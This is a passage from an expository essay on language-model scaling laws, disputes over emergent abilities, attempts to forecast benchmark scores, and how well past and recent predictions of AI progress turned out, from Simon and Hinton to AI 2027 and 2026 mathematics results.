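L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third the cost of limited training data. Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusion, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

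L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14%. For Gopher, which used about the same amount of computation, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. Gopher is larger but was trained on less data, which raises its loss by more than its size lowers it.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. The formula correctly predicted which model would be better, but nobody could have predicted a seven-point gain on MMLU from a difference of 0.05 in the loss.

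### The correction of the fit

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph, and found that the original formula did not fit them. One cause was rounding, because shortening the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values, as the original team confirmed. This error also made the margin of uncertainty so narrow that achieving it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

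The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. This is close to the original formula's 1.94, but the two formulas imply different limits on further improvement. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data, which is slightly lower than the 1.82 the corrected formula gives for a perfect predictor.

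The original and corrected formulas also imply different splits of a compute budget between model size and training data. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter under the original formula and about 20 under the corrected one. Chinchilla was trained at 20 because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the ratio by two other methods, which did not depend on the faulty fit.

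*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more data than this because small models are cheaper to run.

A scaling law is also specific to a particular kind of data and training method. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code, they found that as computation increased, the best model size grew slightly faster than the best amount of data. Nguyen contrasts such regularities with the law of gravity, which covers both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit. Predictions in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the open problems for their theory.

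### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that training. Instead, it trained smaller models in the same way and fitted a power law to their losses, with a constant added for the loss that no model can avoid. The largest of these models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

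OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's ability to write short Python programs, using a set of problems called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and assumed that this average would approach zero as a power law in computation. It fitted the power law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

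OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which differs from an ordinary test score. Pass rates of 50% and 50% on two problems have the same average logarithm as pass rates of 25% and 100%, but the first pair averages 50% and the second averages 62.5%.

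OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as its example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome happened to go against those odds. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did well.

Outsiders cannot check the forecasts in detail, because the report does not disclose GPT-4's size, data or computation.

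### Emergent abilities

A smooth fall in the loss can hide a large change in one ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses these digits at random has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, on each of them. If it learned to get every one right, its average loss would fall by only 0.000023.

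Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. They conclude that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

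For example, on a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Some methods also helped only large models. Asking for a chain of thought improved results only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, so anyone who had tried it on small models would have concluded it was useless. But these thresholds can change. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions worsened the results of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, yet other researchers soon achieved the same behaviour in smaller models of a different design.

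Researchers once blamed a model's design for a failure that turned out to come from a lack of scale. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training to predict the next token, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla failed too. Then PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training computation, scored above chance without the proposed change.

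### How scoring creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

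| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

As accuracy per token improves, the number of correct tokens rises steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten.

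Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because the model gets a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 49% to 51% raises the score from zero to one. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 100%, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, the largest model did much better than the others on longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

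They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules. As a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They even produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

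The formula for exact match treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. But measured accuracy fell roughly as the formula predicts when answers got longer.

### Why smooth measures do not settle the dispute

For many purposes, only a fully correct answer is useful. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Partial credit also doesn't measure whether a model can carry out a dangerous task from start to finish. In these cases, the jump in useful answers is real, even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

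Finding a smooth curve afterwards is also different from predicting its next point. Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from the loss at what model size the scores would rise. Wei again gave the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as a reason emergence matters in a later reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

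Researchers can forecast a score from a smooth measure if they can extrapolate the measure accurately and know how it determines the score. For long answers, the extrapolation has to be very precise. An accuracy of 98% per token makes 13% of 100-token answers fully correct, while 99% makes 37% fully correct. An error of one percentage point in per-token accuracy here changes the forecast share of correct answers by a factor of almost three.

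Some abrupt changes may not be caused by scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responds to the criticism of threshold scores by using continuous internal measures, and still reports discontinuous behaviour. These models are small, so the result does not show that jumps in large models have the same cause. Scoring explains the jumps in arithmetic and many multiple-choice results well, but that does not prove that every ability grows smoothly.

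### Later attempts to predict task scores

Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast even with a good scaling law for the probability of the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose a small model assigns 10% to the right option and 8% to the most likely wrong one, with the rest going to other text, so it answers correctly. If a larger model assigns them 20% and 25%, it answers incorrectly, although the probability of the right option has doubled. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

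In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto avoided the cost of training a series of models by using the published scores of about 100 existing ones. They found that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences between models across standard tests, and that families of models differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computation into these factors. A model's score on a harder task is an S-shaped function of these factors. They used this method to closely predict how well GPT-4 works as an agent (a system that takes a series of actions) from its scores on simpler tests. But a model has no test scores until it is trained, so a forecast made before training must assume that the new model will turn computation into ability as efficiently as its predecessors.

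Charlie Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which all available models still score at chance, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. By varying the amount of extra training and fitting a curve, they estimated the size at which the ability would appear without extra training. They tested the method on four benchmarks for which the answer was already known. In some cases it correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. By comparison, PaLM used about eight times as much as GPT-3.

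In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing data to see how often task scores follow a predictable trend. Scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the others, they followed irregular patterns, such as sudden jumps or declines with scale. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely, so a law that holds in one laboratory's set-up may fail in another's.

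### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, but developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a simple power law does not fit it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, instead fits an S-shaped curve to accuracy on problems kept out of training. The curve's main parameters are the ceiling that accuracy approaches and the computation needed to get halfway there.

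The experiments took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Some choices of training method changed the ceiling on accuracy, while others mainly changed how quickly accuracy approached it. A method that is ahead early in training can therefore fall behind later. With a stable method, Khatri and colleagues successfully extrapolated the accuracy of a 100,000-processor-hour run from its earlier stages. Such forecasts are made during training and apply to new problems of the kind the model is practising.

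Computation at answer time follows regular patterns too. The simplest way to use more of it is to let a model try repeatedly. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues applied this approach to real software bugs. A model that fixed 15.9% of them on the first attempt fixed 56% within 250 attempts. The gain is useful only if something, such as a set of tests for the program, can pick out the successful attempt.

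Brown and colleagues found that, with more attempts, success over a whole set of problems often improves roughly as a power law, even though the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this to a small number of very hard problems. For example, if the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, an average of 1/(k + 1) of the problems remain unsolved after k attempts. The easy problems are soon solved, and the hard ones slow further progress. The forecast therefore depends on the success rates of the hardest problems, which take the most attempts to measure.

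### What can be forecast before training

These results support forecasts over very different distances.

| Quantity | Distance of the forecast | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 10,000 times the computation | The same training method and similar data |
| Average logarithm of the pass rate on short programs | 1,000 times the computation | Small models sometimes succeed |
| Whether an ability will appear | Up to 4 times the computation, in some cases | Extra training on the task makes it appear in smaller models |

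The first two distances come from a single model that OpenAI itself trained and reported on, so they show that such forecasts can succeed, but not how often. Forecasts for reinforcement learning and repeated attempts usually start from a trained model, so a developer who wants to make them before pretraining must also predict what that model will be like.

Scaling laws account for increases in scale better than for changes in training method. A law fitted to models that answer immediately does not describe models trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Kaplan's exponents, for example, could not have predicted the effects of this training, because they were fitted to models that had not received it.

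## Forecasts of AI ability and how they turned out

Most claims about what AI will be able to do, and when, are judgements based on a general sense of how fast the field is moving, rather than on a theorem or a scaling law. The best-known ones either overestimated or underestimated progress, though several were more careful than later retellings suggest.

### Famous predictions

At a meeting of operations researchers in 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon recalled in a 1998 email that they published them in 1958. The first was that a computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, that one would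 write music of aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Simon and Newell based their forecasts on the machines of the day and the speed of research. One computer already designed small electric motors, another played checkers fairly well, and a third composed music. But IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, about thirty years after their deadline. The clearest examples of important new theorems proved by computers date from 2026.

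The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He wrote that the chess programs of the time could not play even amateur chess, and in 1967 one of their successors, Mac Hack, beat him. A popular story wrongly has him claiming that no computer could ever play good chess. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, adds that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s.

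In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better". The fuller text in *Is the Singularity Near?* continues, "It might be ten years", but many retellings leave this out.

Radiologists are still in demand. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2025, Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*).

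The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad, since hospitals needed radiologists, but the prediction is harder to judge. Staff numbers and salaries measure the demand for radiologists, not whether a program reads scans more accurately than they do.

In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, on a small scale and with an employee in each car. Its competitor Waymo had begun carrying members of the public without a driver in October 2020, in one area near Phoenix. A car could therefore drive itself in 2020, but only in a place its developers had prepared for, and nowhere near the scale Musk had predicted.

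Yann LeCun, by contrast, expected too little of language models. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he gave the example of an object that moves when someone pushes the table it is on. He argued that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots answered such questions correctly. In Guerzhoy's terms, LeCun's claim was about learnability, and he underestimated how much a model can infer about tables from texts that never state the rule. The correct answers don't show that the models understand physics in general, which was his larger concern.

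### Was early AI forecasting mostly hype?

Muehlhauser found one period of inflated expectations about human-level machines, from about 1956 to 1973, after reading histories of the field and tracking down the original sources of many predictions. He was testing a common belief, supported by failures like Simon's, that AI researchers have always promised too much and that people should discount today's forecasts as well.

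The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Few researchers then expected human-level AI soon. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues that disappointment could follow the excitement.

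Some early forecasts were as bold as their reputation suggests. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to design ever better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Two of the most quoted examples are weaker evidence. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. Comparative advantage is about relative cost, so this qualifies the forecast but doesn't retract it. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky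 denied having said it. The article also exaggerated what the robot Shakey could do and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

Not all researchers were so optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. Backpropagation, a method for training such networks, became popular 23 years later.

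Muehlhauser's review is not a sound basis for estimating how often AI forecasts fail. He calls his search non-systematic, and 46 of the 65 forecasts in the collection he examined came from three sets of people: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and the subjects of one interview series. Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to publish a date. His findings do weaken the argument that forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly predicted human-level AI, since most of the failed forecasts came from one generation.

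### The contest on MATH and MMLU

Forecasts can be scored for accuracy only if they are numerical and anyone can check the results by a fixed date. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up such a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

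| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images altered to mislead | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. Both the MATH and the MMLU results fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions.

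Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, which could be part of the explanation. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. The score achieved in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

The size of the error on MATH also depended on luck. Google's Minerva model, which set the record, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the contest measured progress. Without Minerva, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have *overestimated* progress. When advances come in large jumps, a comparison on a single date is weak evidence of whether a forecaster understood the trend.

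Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them a year later in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly. Their median forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing systems would already give about 74.2%.

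He had also listed in advance where he expected improvements to come from. Most of the list was right, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. He warns that two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill.

### Olympiad gold and the 2026 panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on risks to humanity. Some were experts on the topics and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of past predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions, including four on AI benchmarks. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

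| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, AI systems scored high enough for a gold medal, though none solved the sixth problem. A year later, several systems got perfect scores.

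Better language models drove all four outcomes, so each group made something closer to one large error than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. The experts were still clearly less wrong about AI.

Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The two groups were nearly equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

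Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so their scores gave little help in deciding whose views on the distant future to trust.

The institute now surveys a standing panel. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, panelists expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

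At the end of 2024, Metaculus users expected the site's "first general AI system" around 2031. By July 2026, their forecast had moved more than a year later, to October 2032, during rapid progress on benchmarks. That month, their forecast for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, was August 2028.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario included many numerical predictions that others could check, and the group itself graded the first of them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

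The graders gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, the graders averaged within each category first, which gave an overall pace of about 0.65. The mean over all 15 predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84.

The largest surprise was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Flaws in the test may have contributed to the shortfall. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that an audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so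 even a programmer who solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84%.

OpenAI's finances were closer to the forecast. Its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Revenue was further ahead of the forecast by the time of a later discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. On METR's time horizons, the pace was either 0.66 or 1.04, depending on whether one uses the graph the group published, which contained an error, or the corrected curve, which rose more slowly.

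The scenario was also faster than its writers' median expectation when they published it, so a pace below 1 did not by itself refute their views. They still moved their own dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The date changed partly because models' time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

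A larger revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, a company will probably have AI systems in 2027 that it would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

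The verdict on the scenario has therefore changed from behind schedule to ahead of schedule within a year, and the change depends on its least certain quantity. METR would not be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. In the earlier grading, AI's speed-up of research counted as behind schedule mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how large it had been at the start of 2025.

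### FrontierMath and the mathematics of 2026

AI improved at mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, with 50 research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models.

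The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of Tier 4. In June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. If the same share of the original tier was faulty, a perfect solver could still have scored about 58% at launch. The corrections therefore explain little of the gap between the two scores.

FrontierMath problems have known answers, while open problems do not. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, discusses two of them:

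- The first construction of a non-sofic group. Groups are the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the sofic ones are those that permutations of finite sets can imitate arbitrarily well. Nobody had known whether any other kind exists.
- A result in Ramsey theory. Take some points, join every pair with a line, and give each line one of k colours. With enough points, some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. The result is that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with k.

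Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, called all ten results extraordinarily impressive and said he had not necessarily expected to see the second problem solved in his lifetime. But he did not think that models had overtaken people in every part of mathematics. Models work so much faster than people that he would expect far more results if they had.

He noticed that almost all the most famous problems solved by models were solved with counterexamples instead of proofs. These include the Jacobian conjecture, the unit distance conjecture and both problems above. He is cautious about the pattern, because models can prove difficult statements too, and it isn't obvious what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved, for instance, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. One could describe this theorem as a counterexample to the claim that no number is "large enough",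 but nobody would, because the difficulty is in proving something about all the odd numbers beyond that point. Researchers would have to sort problems by where the difficulty lies before they could decide whether models are better at finding counterexamples than proofs.

Gowers expected his account to become outdated quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check line by line, but OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. This looks like the flood of results that Gowers had noted was missing. Whether it weakens his argument depends on how many of the results are correct and how much they matter to mathematicians.

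### Where the errors come from

Many forecasters had too little data to estimate a trend. When Steinhardt's contest opened, the published results on MATH came from only a couple of models, none of which used a chain of thought. One commenter on his 2022 report cited a precedent as a reason for much wider forecast ranges. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

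A detailed model can also be wrong because it relies on a trend drawn from little data. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers would be able to afford enough computation for transformative AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a retrospective quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that her figures for spending and the price of computation were close. But she estimated that algorithmic progress, which lets developers achieve more with the same computation, would be 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% rate multiplies the effect of computation by 3.7, while a 200% rate multiplies it by 243. She based her estimate mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task on which the easy improvements had already been made. Cotra had said that she was least certain about this part of the model.

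Other errors come from a test that is easier than the ability it stands for. The founders of AI thought that great chess must require the core of human intelligence, so they expected a chess champion to be nearly a general intelligence. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing but play chess. Software tests can also be easier than the work they stand for. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected models to handle tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy and inexpensive to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the actual ratio at around 20. It also finds that on ordinary tasks inside AI companies, models manage only a half or a third of the length they reach in METR's tests.

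Forecasters prefer tasks with a clear result, which are often also the easiest for developers to train models on. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives this as a reason for caution about a set of forecasts made in January 2026. By mid-August, the mathematics forecasts had proved far too conservative, as AI systems had earned perfect Olympiad scores and solved more than a dozen open questions. The logistics forecasts were roughly on track. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one had managed a child's birthday party unaided.

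A high test score also does not always mean that a tool is useful in practice, as with radiologists. In a randomized trial, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took *longer* when they could use AI tools from early 2025. But practical use does not always lag behind test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%, yet the same participants underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

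### Sceptics who were right, and how to keep score

Sceptics have often been right about particular methods and dates. Muehlhauser concludes that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, and nobody has programmed one to do what Minsky had in mind.

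In Steinhardt's contest, progress in resisting misleading images was slower than the forecasters expected, while progress in mathematics was rapid. Those who doubted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were right. Because these forecasts named a task and a date, they were much easier to get right than a claim that no language model would ever learn something, which a single later system can refute.

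Collections of famous quotations are a poor way to compare optimists with sceptics. People remember the most extreme statements and repeat them without the qualifications, as with Hinton's "It might be ten years". Some quotations, like Minsky's in *Life*, may not be genuine. LeCun's forecast about the table and Musk's about robotaxis are fair examples of bad forecasts, but they don't show how often either man was right.

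A complete list of predictions is better evidence of accuracy than selected examples. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. *Situational Awareness A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight main predictions from a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as still undecided and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

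Even a complete list of forecasts does not measure skill unless we know how hard they were, because an author who predicts only safe things will get most of them right. The Forecasting Research Institute accounts for difficulty by comparing people with simple rules that answer the same questions. Stating probabilities also helps. *Hurtling through 2026* gives five tasks about an 80% chance each of being done by the end of the year and another five about a 20% chance each, so its author should expect about five successes. By mid-August, models had clearly completed two of the tasks, a simple video game and the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably completed a third, writing a choose-your-own-adventure game. A fourth was arguable, because models had produced the mathematics for a paper in a top journal but perhaps could not yet explain it well enough to write the paper themselves.

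## What tests can show about the limits of one model

Nobody can grade a forecast until its date arrives, but anyone with access to a finished model can test it at once. If the model fails every time, the failures limit how often it can succeed under the same conditions. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

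p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Sixty failures therefore put the success rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%.

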